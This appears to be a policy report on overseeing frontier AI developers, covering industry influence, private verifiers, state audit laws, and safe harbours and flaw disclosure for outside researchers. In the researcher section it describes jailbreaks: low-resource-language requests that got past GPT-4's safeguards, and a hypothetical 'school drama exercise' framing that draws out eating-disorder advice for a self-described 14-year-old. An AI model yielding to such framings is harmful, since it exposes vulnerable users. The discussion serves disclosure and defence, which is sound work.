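| --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
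| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, or influence over researchers | 10 |
| Information management, or control over what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. The study is now mostly of historical interest, because the interviews took place before the second Trump administration and the incidents of 2026. It is also small, and it records what experts believed, so it can't show how often these channels changed a decision. It still shows that lobbying is only one of the ways companies influence policy. A company that persuades officials that AI safety is a matter for voluntary audits may not need to lobby against a licensing law.

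OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, according to its disclosures. Election funding soon became much larger. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political groups that opposes strict AI rules, with more than $100 million. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

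These sums show that the industry cares about policy and that its members want different things, but not what effect the spending had. Trump already opposed more regulation, so he might have signed a voluntary accord without any lobbying. The companies also don't always get what they want. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, for example. Officials can make use of the disagreement between developers by asking each company to point out the weaknesses in another's proposal. This helps less where all the developers share an interest, such as keeping audit reports private.

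### How scientific panels handle the companies

The *International AI Safety Report* uses industry's knowledge differently. Independent experts write it, and an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations gives them feedback. Companies only comment on drafts, as civil society groups do, and the writers decide what to change.

This arrangement lets a company correct a mistake without giving it a veto. Readers can also see from the list of reviewers who had a chance to influence the text, though not what they asked for. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also publishes reviewers' comments and its authors' replies. The AI report could do the same, leaving out confidential details. Readers could then see, for instance, whether a company had asked for a softer description of a risk and what evidence it had offered.

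The report's independence has limits. UK AISI, which provides its secretariat, depends on companies for access to their models. The report's writers rely mostly on published research, some of it by developers, and cannot properly weigh undisclosed internal test results.

The United Nations General Assembly established a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, and members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The panel summarises the evidence for governments each year but doesn't tell them what policy to adopt.

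The UN panel's limit on affiliations stops one company from filling the panel but still allows company employees to join. The EU's scientific panel is stricter and requires its members to be independent of AI providers. A complete ban makes sense there because the panel's warnings can lead to an investigation of a particular company. The UN panel only summarises evidence, so it could accept a few members with industry ties if they took no part in writing passages about their own employers.

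The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's first members in February 2026 over American opposition. The United States, which has the most power over leading developers, is therefore the government least likely to take the panel's advice. The panel also can't make companies give it information, so it may lack important facts even if it has the right members.

### Safeguards for industry advice

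The best argument for listening to companies is that only they know the answers to some questions. If officials want developers to report rogue agents within 72 hours, they need to know whether a company's monitoring can detect them that fast, and only the company has the logs. Officials who refuse to ask may write a rule that is impossible to follow or easy to evade. Clayton made a similar argument when he called for candid talks between government and industry that would keep officials informed without holding developers back.

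This argument supports asking companies for facts but is a much weaker reason to let them choose the rule. An engineer at OpenAI may know how many false alarms a monitor produces, but has no special authority on how much risk the public should accept. Officials can also check some of the facts. If a company says a 72-hour deadline is impossible, a government tester could ask for records of the company's last ten incidents and see how long each stage took.

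A common proposal is to publish what companies submit. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) studied public comments on American regulations and found that agencies changed their rules to suit business commenters but did not appear to do so for others. Publishing the comments clearly hadn't stopped business from having more influence, but the study couldn't have detected that influence without them. Officials dealing with AI companies should also publish notes of their meetings, since the most important requests may never appear in a formal submission. For example, the companies' red lines for the White House's testing framework reached officials without the public seeing them.

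Balanced membership is another safeguard. American law already requires federal advisory committees to balance the points of view they represent, although what counts as balance is debatable. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, studied votes by experts who advise the US Food and Drug Administration on medicines. Members with financial ties only to the company seeking approval were more likely to vote for its product, while members with ties to both that company and its competitors showed no clear bias. For AI, this suggests that an adviser who works for a single developer is a bigger concern than one who has consulted for several. Ties to several developers may not prevent bias on questions where all developers want the same answer, so a panel would still need members with no ties to the industry.

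The evidence on moves between government and industry is mixed. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Clients were apparently paying for the connection as well as the lobbyist's expertise. But in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that more American bank regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict. That fits poorly with the idea that regulators go easy on banks in return for jobs. Banks may instead hire regulators because they understand complicated rules.

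A total ban on hiring from AI companies would therefore deprive governments of a lot of expertise for an uncertain benefit. A narrower rule could require new officials to sell their shares and stay out of decisions about a former employer for two years. Officials who leave for a developer could face a similar ban on lobbying their old colleagues. These rules wouldn't remove shared assumptions, which is one reason to recruit from universities and civil society too.

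Wei and colleagues also recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funded independently of the industry. This is probably the most valuable safeguard, because it makes the others work better. An official who understands how a company monitors its agents can tell a practical objection from an excuse, and an advocacy group with its own engineers can challenge the company's evidence in the same meeting.

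## Proposals for licensed private verifiers and new oversight bodies

Few governments have enough technical staff to supervise frontier developers on their own. Some scholars and legislators propose licensing private organisations to do much of the work, and others want a new national body. The proposals differ in who would hold the technical knowledge, who would pay and what would make developers comply.

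### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield sees two weaknesses in current AI rules. As Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, explains, governments leave companies and industry standards bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, which she calls a democratic deficit. There is also no established science for measuring AI risks, so officials can't write detailed technical rules as they can for medicines. Her remedy, which she developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is a "regulatory market". For biological weapons, it might work like this:

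1. The government sets an outcome. For example, a model must not raise the risk of a non-state group developing a biological weapon above the risk from existing tools.
2. Private organisations apply for licences to act as regulators, and have to show the government that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Each developer must choose one of the licensed regulators and pay for its oversight.
4. The private regulator turns the outcome into specific requirements, such as a set of tests, and checks that the developer meets them.
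5. The government keeps checking the private regulators and can withdraw the licence of one whose methods fall short.

Under older forms of outcome-based regulation, developers would work out the requirements themselves. Hadfield gives that job to independent private regulators, which legislators usually call independent verification organisations (IVOs), or verifiers. The verifiers would hold most of the technical knowledge, and could probably pay staff better than a government can. Developers would have a legal duty to buy oversight from them, which would give the system its force.

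The government would only need to judge whether a verifier's method works, not know the best way to make a model safe. Judging this is fairly easy for self-driving cars, where officials can compare accident rates with those of human drivers. It is much harder for rare disasters. Suppose a careless verifier oversees five models for three years, and each model has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance of no disaster is 0.99¹⁵, or about 86%, so the careless verifier would probably have the same clean record as an excellent one.

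Officials would therefore have to test the verifiers directly. They could give each one a model with a hidden dangerous ability and see which verifiers find it. This would take fewer experts than evaluating every frontier model, but the government would still need some of its own.

### Certification in return for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), proposes that the government authorise and oversee several private certifying bodies. Developers could voluntarily join one. If the body confirmed that a developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would gain protection from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over harm caused by customers' misuse of its models.

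If a criminal used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital's computers, for example, the hospital could sue the criminal but probably not the developer. The protection might not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, because no customer misused the model.

Ball would regulate whole companies instead of individual models, since developers update their models almost weekly. A certifying body could then examine internal deployment and safety practices as well as released products. It could also pass safety information between competitors, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

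In Ball's plan, as in Hadfield's, private bodies would hold most of the technical knowledge. Developers would join for the legal protection, so a developer that expects to lose few lawsuits has little reason to take part. The protection may also leave victims with a claim only against a criminal who can't pay. A lenient certifier would therefore do more harm than in Hadfield's market, because its certificate would also take away some people's right to compensation. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but legislators would have to be confident in them before removing those claims.

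### Choosing a lenient verifier

The main objection to both plans is that developers would choose and pay the organisations that judge them. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this gives verifiers a financial incentive that may conflict with high safety standards.

Letting developers choose among verifiers can make mistaken approvals more likely even if everyone is honest. Suppose each of five verifiers has an independent 10% chance of mistakenly approving an unsafe model. A developer that must accept the first verdict has a 10% chance of getting the model approved. If it can quietly try all five and use any approval, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

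Supporters of private verification expect competition among verifiers to improve standards. This could happen if business customers preferred developers with a strict verifier. But verifiers also compete for developers that are in a hurry to release a model and may prefer a quick, easy review.

One fix is for the government to assign verifiers. Random assignment was part of a package of reforms that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more truthful. But assigning verifiers would weaken the competition that Hadfield relies on to produce better methods, since a verifier would get work regardless of how good its methods were. The government could restore some competition by assigning more work to the verifiers that are best at finding hidden faults.

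The threat of losing a licence should also discourage leniency, because a verifier could lose its whole business over one bad certificate. The threat is less believable if there are only two or three capable verifiers, since closing one would leave developers without oversight. Suspending a verifier from one type of evaluation would be a more realistic penalty.

Neither fix helps if the developer can withhold the evidence. A verifier that depends on the developer's goodwill for access has a reason to be lenient even if someone else pays it. The law should therefore require developers to give verifiers the access they need, including to internal models.

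Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding should apply only to the version, use and conditions that the verifier examined. Otherwise a developer could advertise last year's certificate after changing the model. They also think lawmakers, not verifiers, should decide which systems need independent evaluation, so that verifiers can't create demand for their own services.

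### Compulsory insurance

LawAI proposes instead that the law require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer would assess a developer's safety before setting the premium, and could charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it. Insurers would need the technical knowledge to make these assessments, and developers would pay for it through their premiums.

The developer could still choose its insurer, but leniency would cost the insurer money, as it did for Germany's early boiler inspectors.

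But this incentive applies only to losses up to the policy's limit. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage and a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion, and its policy pays at most $1 billion. The average yearly loss to the public is $110 million, but the insurer expects to pay only $11 million. A safeguard that prevents both accidents for $20 million a year is worth having, but the insurer would lower the premium by about $11 million at most, so a developer that considered only the premium would not buy it. The discount could cover the safeguard's cost only if the policy limit exceeded $10 billion.

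Few insurers might accept such a limit, especially without past accidents from which to estimate the risk. Insurance also pays only when the developer is legally liable. If victims can't prove which model caused the harm, or if a dangerous incident injures nobody, the insurer loses nothing. And an insurer has no particular reason to publish what it learns, so the public might know only that a developer is insured.

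Insurance seems best suited to fairly common harms of moderate size. Legislators could require it for those harms and have a public body or an assigned verifier look for catastrophic risks.

### What Illinois and California require

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. The act broadly follows the California and New York disclosure laws, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that only Illinois requires an independent audit. In September, California enacted two laws about auditors. The table summarises the final text of all three laws.

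| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must developers hire an auditor? | Large developers must, every year from 2028 | No | No |
| State approval of auditors | None | Optional designation as an IVO | Compulsory registration from 2029 for audits of controls needed to comply with state law |
| Who pays | The developer | The assessed party may pay market rates | The audited party may pay reasonable fees |
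| Who receives the findings | The public and two state offices, with redactions | No rule on publishing findings | The audited party |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one | Possible loss of designation | Possible removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check whether a developer has complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, and to assess the developer's internal controls. This is narrower than an audit for catastrophic risk, which is how Kalkar and colleagues describe it. The auditor doesn't have to test a model, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it carefully.

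The access rules are stronger. Auditors must receive all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require auditors to read the materials on its premises and can restrict note-taking. These limits are reasonable for details of a safety filter but could make a long review very difficult.

The auditor's report must explain any material deviations from the rules and describe the audit's methods. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a redacted version and send that version to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Even if these officials ask to see the report, the developer can keep its redactions. The Attorney General may therefore have to decide whether to investigate without seeing the most important passages. The legislature could fix this by having the auditor send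 the full report directly to the state.

A bad audit doesn't stop a developer from releasing or using a model, but it could give the Attorney General evidence for a fine, because a developer that breaks its own safety framework violates the act. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue even for a developer that only just counts as large, with $500 million in revenue.

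The Illinois act lets developers choose their auditors but bans payment that depends on the results. It also bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a commercial partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic would count.

California's *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires auditors to avoid any financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They can't audit their own work or assign anyone who, within the past year, was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own independence rules instead.

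An earlier version of AB 1405 would have banned auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of auditing it. The final law's ban on seeking or accepting such a job applies only while they are working on the audit. An auditor could still apply to the developer days after finishing, so the hope of a job could influence the report.

SB 813 changed even more. Its earlier versions, as recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. This resembled Ball's proposal to give developers legal protection in return for certification, but the protection was weaker because a victim could still have won.

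The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. This is fairer to victims but gives developers much less reason to hire an IVO. The law sets no safety outcome for IVOs to apply. Instead, by 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for becoming an IVO and the procedures for suspending or removing one. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

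SB 813 creates the licensed verifiers in Hadfield's plan but omits its state-set outcomes and its requirement to buy oversight. Illinois requires developers to buy an audit but does not license auditors. California could adopt Illinois's purchase requirement, and Illinois could adopt California's licensing. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" and sees the California laws as a sign of what other states may do (MLex, 2026).

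Kalkar and colleagues also describe a Connecticut pilot, set up in May 2026, that lets the state select up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against the state's own risk standards. This is closer to Hadfield's plan. According to LawAI, certification under the pilot would help companies in court but not protect them completely. The pilot could provide evidence on whether developers choose the most lenient verifier, provided the state records which verifiers they approach as well as which they hire.

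### Google's proposal for a body like FINRA

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a single national body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, developers would submit models for review up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of deploying a model in the United States.

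Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement, for a body modeled on FINRA. The accord Trump signed with six companies in September did not set up such a body and left each company to choose its own auditor.

A single body would prevent developers from seeking out a lenient verifier. It would also build up technical knowledge across the whole industry, which no company's own auditor would have. But if companies captured it, developers would have no stricter reviewer to compare it with. Google would also be helping to design the body that oversees it.

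Nguyen and colleagues point out that the funding is still undefined, though such plans usually assume that industry will pay. They compare this to credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers whose securities they rated and which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit industry influence by requiring public members to outnumber industry members on its board. This may not be enough, because public members can also develop conflicts of interest.

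They would split the work instead. Funders outside the industry would pay for writing safety standards, and AI companies would pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations, such as RAND for national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology for civil rights. Companies would commit to several years of funding and model access in a single agreement, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either.

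This is a better design than giving the public more seats on the board, because the people who decide what counts as safe would not depend on the industry's money. But it would take longer to set up, and its evaluators would still have to compete with developers for staff. A body with early access to every frontier model would also attract spies, so it would need security as good as the developers' own.

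### A deadline without a power to block

If the body can't delay a release, a 30-day review also works poorly when developers submit models at the same time. Suppose a thorough review takes 500 person-days and the body has 25 testers. They need 20 working days for one model, which just fits into 30 calendar days. If two developers submit models in the same week, the testers can do only about half of the planned work on each before the deadline, and both developers may then release their models anyway.

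The review then binds developers only as far as the testers' capacity allows. More submissions, harder tests and late access all lead to less testing, and the public bears the extra risk. This is a serious concern in the United States because CAISI has a small budget.

If the body could block releases, a shortage of testers would delay developers' models and give developers a good reason to support more funding for the testers. However, an understaffed body with an unlimited power to block could hold back a safe and useful model for months. A reasonable compromise would start the 30 days only when the testers have full access, allow one extension with written reasons, and let the body stop a release after a serious finding.

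Making the review compulsory, as Hassabis proposes for the later stage, would not necessarily solve this, because a law could require developers to submit a model for testing without requiring the model to pass. The law would need to state what happens if the body finds that a model can help build a weapon, and who hears the developer's appeal.

Hadfield's proposed registry of frontier models would be one way to enforce a decision. Developers would confidentially tell the government each model's size, training data, test results and known risks. They wouldn't have to meet any safety standard to register, but commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model. If the government suspended a registration, customers would have to stop using the model.

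The registry would need far fewer technical staff than an evaluation body. But someone would still have to judge when a risk justified suspending a model's registration, and a suspension would do little about a model that its developer uses only internally. Since Hadfield and two colleagues first proposed the idea in 2023, New York and Illinois have created registration requirements, but for large developers instead of individual models.

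### The federal bills

Members of Congress have proposed making private verification compulsory nationwide. A discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have required CAISI to license most of the IVOs that assess frontier models for catastrophic risk. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, reached the House in July with bipartisan support. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would require large frontier developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department. LawAI adds that the IVOs would report to federal overseers.

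Kalkar and colleagues, writing after California enacted SB 813 in September, still list the FRONTIER Act among proposed laws. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The federal bill would go further than Illinois by having verifiers check whether developers are reducing catastrophic risks, and by having them do so twice as often, every six months. But a developer could still finish an assessment in January, start using a much more capable model in February and face no further review until July. The law could address this by also requiring an assessment whenever a developer makes a large change, including to a model it uses only internally.

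LawAI counts the FRONTIER Act among the plans under which developers would typically select and pay their verifiers, so it shares those plans' conflict of interest. A less obvious risk is that verifiers would also need to keep the Commerce Department satisfied. The White House removed the director of Commerce's own testing centre after four days, reportedly over his ties to Anthropic, and an administration could put similar pressure on a verifier by threatening its licence. Fixed licence terms and a right of appeal to a court would help protect verifiers.

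Any such law would also mean a change of direction for the White House. Trump's June order ruled out mandatory government licensing or clearance of models. The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers, not models, so its supporters could argue that it is compatible with the order. But it would still prevent developers from refusing an outside assessment.

### Dividing the work between public and private bodies

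Governments can divide evaluations between public and private bodies. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes in other industries and developed a three-step logic for dividing the work. The division depends on how much harm the technology could do, how sensitive the information is that the auditor needs, and how much it costs to verify the company's claims. The higher these are, the stronger the case for a public body to do the work.

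Take a test of whether a new model could help someone without training to build a biological weapon:

- **Harm:** A mistake could contribute to many deaths, and the victims could not be compensated afterwards.
- **Sensitivity:** The testers need dangerous technical knowledge to judge the model's answers. Some of the best comparisons may be classified.
- **Cost of verification:** The testers need versions without safeguards and perhaps access to the weights, and few outsiders could check their conclusions.

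All three considerations favour a public body such as CAISI or UK AISI. It could hire specialists from a private organisation like SecureBio, but it should choose them, set the tests and control the results.

Now take a yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The auditor might check that the right manager approved each release, that former employees can no longer open confidential files and that the company reported incidents on time:

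- **Harm:** A missed signature is unlikely to cause a disaster by itself, although repeated failures could let a dangerous model through.
- **Sensitivity:** The records contain trade secrets, but most of them don't contain information that could help to build a weapon.
- **Cost of verification:** The auditor can compare approvals, access logs and dates with written rules. A second auditor could repeat a sample of the work fairly cheaply.

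A private auditor can do this under public oversight, as Illinois will require from 2028, although the Illinois act doesn't provide for anyone to repeat the work. Stein and colleagues propose a similar division of work. They want public bodies directly involved in safety-critical model tests, especially tests that need grey-box or white-box access, and think private auditors may be more efficient for governance audits, security audits and black-box tests.

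The division is sensible, but some evaluations don't belong entirely to one side. An audit of how well a developer protects its model weights resembles security work that private firms already do in other industries. If the likely thief is a foreign intelligence service, though, the auditor may need classified information about its methods. A private firm could do most of that audit and leave simulating an attack to a government team.

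The logic also depends on the public body being competent and free to report what it finds. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff for this work. CAISSI is much smaller, and the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. Giving the bioweapons test to a private verifier wouldn't solve the problem of sensitive information, so Congress would do better to fund the public body properly and protect its right to report. The body could send its full findings to a congressional committee with security clearance, and at least tell the public which models it had tested and whether it had asked for a delay.

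## Researchers and civil society groups without a company's permission

Most people who study AI systems, or challenge what the systems do, have no contract with a developer. They include university scientists, journalists, artists, advocacy groups and people who sue over harm. Unlike embedded evaluators, they don't have to negotiate over what they can publish. But they rarely have access to a company's internal information, and the company can close their accounts.

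### What outsiders can use

Anyone can sign up for a chatbot and test it, or pay to send it thousands of questions through the developer's API, the interface that programmers use. Outsiders can also read system cards and court filings, and they can run a model on their own computers if the developer has published its weights. Researchers without special permission found, for example, that requests in less widely used languages could get past GPT-4's safeguards.

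The terms of service for popular systems forbid much of this testing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney did so most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised other people's work, and it changed its terms to threaten legal action over such research. Researchers can test open-weight models without risking account bans, but they often want to test the systems that millions of people use.

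Researchers also worry about lawsuits. American law lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or bypass technology that protects copyrighted work. When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

These risks affect what the public learns. Longpre and colleagues say that some researchers choose milder topics to stay out of trouble, and that most of the work in early 2024 was on models from Meta and OpenAI. A company that bans testers could therefore look safer than its competitors only because fewer people have published flaws in its models.

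*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) found that robust research through an API can be expensive, and that most developers didn't make clear when they changed a model or its filters. If a flaw disappears, an outsider can't tell whether the company fixed the model, added a filter or switched to a different version.

### A safe harbour for one researcher

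Suppose a university researcher discovers that a chatbot will tell a user who claims to be 14 how to hide an eating disorder if the user presents the request as a school drama exercise. The company's terms ban users from getting round its safeguards, as she did in her test. She could lose her account, which she needs for all her other work, so she has a good reason to keep quiet.

A safe harbour is a promise or rule that protects good-faith researchers from account bans or legal action. Longpre and colleagues want companies to promise both. A company would agree not to sue a researcher and would waive the terms that forbid her tests. If someone else sued her, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith. It would also try not to penalise her account, and would restore it if it was suspended by mistake.

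In return, she would test only the systems the company had opened to research, avoid other people's data and report the flaw promptly. She would then keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, to give the company time to fix the flaw.

The company still has to distinguish the researcher from someone who wants the harmful advice. Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers register their projects in advance, with their affiliation, API key, topic and timetable. If the company's monitoring flags her account, staff can check whether her requests match the registered topic. If they suspend her anyway, she can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who decides within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

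Registration suits planned projects better than accidental discoveries. A youth worker who came across the same answer would not have registered, and under this plan the company could suspend their account. Appeals should therefore be open to people who haven't registered.

The company also can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution. This matters most for tests of image generators, because producing some images is a crime whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments provide guidelines and, where appropriate, safe harbours of their own for such tests.

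The proposal's most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Otherwise it could withdraw its protection from one who embarrassed it.

### Reporting the flaw to several companies

If the drama exercise also works on two other companies' chatbots, the flaw is shared, and software security has about 30 years of experience with shared flaws. In that field, the finder reports a vulnerability privately, gives the software's maker time to fix it, and then publishes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed a similar process for flaws in AI models. Longpre and other researchers proposed their own ideas for coordinated reporting in 2025, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) built on that work to create a reporting system.

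They first compared 12 existing systems and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. One of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields, while a form from the research organisation MITRE had 53. The researcher in the example would have to find and fill in the right form at each of three companies. There was little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so if she told only one company, the flaw might remain in the other two chatbots.

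With FLARE-AI, she would fill in one form. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If she answers yes to the last of these, the system directs her to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the report, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

Otherwise she fills in at least six fields and can add details such as the model's version. She then chooses the recipients, perhaps the three developers and a public incident database, and the system sends them all the same report. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests also letting recipients subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for instance, would receive every report about a particular Llama model.

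FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, since a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Forty-nine experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, advised on the system, and security researchers tried early versions on real flaws. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether it leads to more reports or faster responses. FLARE-AI also can't make a company reply, so researchers should still be free to publish after 90 days if the company doesn't answer.

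### What companies have promised so far

OpenAI read an early draft of the safe harbour proposal in January 2024 and extended its existing protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues considered this the closest to a full legal safe harbour but thought its scope was still ambiguous. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), by members of the same group, found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for it.

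In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs vulnerability reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith researchers, to exempt them from some terms of service and to support them if a third party sues. The announcement does not name any adopters. It lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but customers can choose whether to adopt the terms.

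Such promises matter because government protection is uncertain. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*).

The drama exercise would not fit easily into the companies' own programmes. OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety flaws in March, but it excludes jailbreaks. The company may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix, so the researcher might qualify. The announcement doesn't say whether she would be safe from a ban.

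Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its main HackerOne programme and asks people to report them by email. It generally presumes that researchers who follow its rules are acting in good faith, but it reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide whether they are, a power that Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to give up. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page gives a different email address for jailbreaks, which could confuse people trying to report them.

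OpenAI's bounty covers attacks in which hidden text hijacks a user's AI agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a forum essay, argues that this threshold is far too high. An attack that works 20% of the time has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so OpenAI should accept reports of such attacks.

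### Letting someone else choose the researchers

Some developers offer selected researchers free credits or deeper access. Harrington and Vermeulen point out that the developer can favour research that matches its own priorities or is less of a commercial threat. Longpre and colleagues report that some applicants never hear back, and that researchers have a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helps. OpenAI also has a network of outside testers, but CyberScoop reports that the company commissions the work and decides who does it. Some members may contribute as little as five to ten hours a year.

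A company that chooses which researchers get access to its models can distort research even if they are all free to publish. Imagine that 50 teams apply to study biological weapons and 50 apply to study harmful advice to teenagers. If the company accepts 18 of the first group and 2 of the second, 90% of the resulting research will be about weapons. Readers may conclude that harmful advice to teenagers is a minor problem when few researchers had the chance to study it.

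Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers let universities, government bodies or nonprofits choose the researchers and hold these organisations responsible for any misuse of their API keys. Meta has done something similar with its social media data, using the University of Michigan as an intermediary.

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further and makes access a legal requirement. Under Article 40, researchers can apply for internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data, and publish their results free of charge.

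A national regulator called the Digital Services Coordinator vets the researchers and sends the request to the platform. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing the data would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or in the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the researchers' needs, and the regulator then decides.

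This would be a good model for AI because the company doesn't choose the researchers and can't simply refuse them. However, Harrington and Vermeulen warn that the legal definition of a research organisation may exclude groups that also do advocacy, which are more likely to study AI's effects on society. The exception for trade secrets would also need strict limits, since a developer could claim that almost everything about a model is secret.

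Article 40 already applies to some AI products. Harrington and Vermeulen think it could cover those that Microsoft, Google and Meta build into very large platforms. Two nonprofits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, have asked Microsoft for data on how people use its Copilot assistant. With similar data, the researcher in the example could find out how many teenagers had received advice about hiding an eating disorder, which she couldn't learn from her own account. But the article covers platform data, so it wouldn't necessarily let her examine the model.

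### Getting evidence in court

If the chatbot's advice had contributed to a girl's illness, her parents might sue. Unlike researchers, they could ask a court to order the company to produce evidence, but they would first have to persuade the judge that they need it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a "Catch-22" in which people can't justify a request for evidence without information that only the company has.

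They identify seven sources of asymmetry between AI companies and the people who challenge them. The table applies these to the parents' case.

| What the company has | Why the parents might need it |
| --- | --- |
| The model | To repeat the conversation with the version their daughter used |
| Data | To find out whether the company trained the model on similar advice |
| Documentation | To learn whether staff knew about the flaw |
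| Logs | To recover their daughter's chats and look for similar ones |
| Expertise | To request the right records and challenge the company's experts |
| Computing power | To run enough tests to show that the answer wasn't a fluke |
| Infrastructure | To search and analyse the records with suitable tools |

Cen and colleagues think that expertise, computing power and infrastructure get too little attention. In the New York Times case, OpenAI let the newspapers' lawyers search its training data on two virtual machines. The Times said it had spent more than 150 hours gathering evidence when the search results on one machine were lost. It blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed the way the lawyers had used the machine. The newspapers had access to the data, but they relied on OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI knew the data far better.

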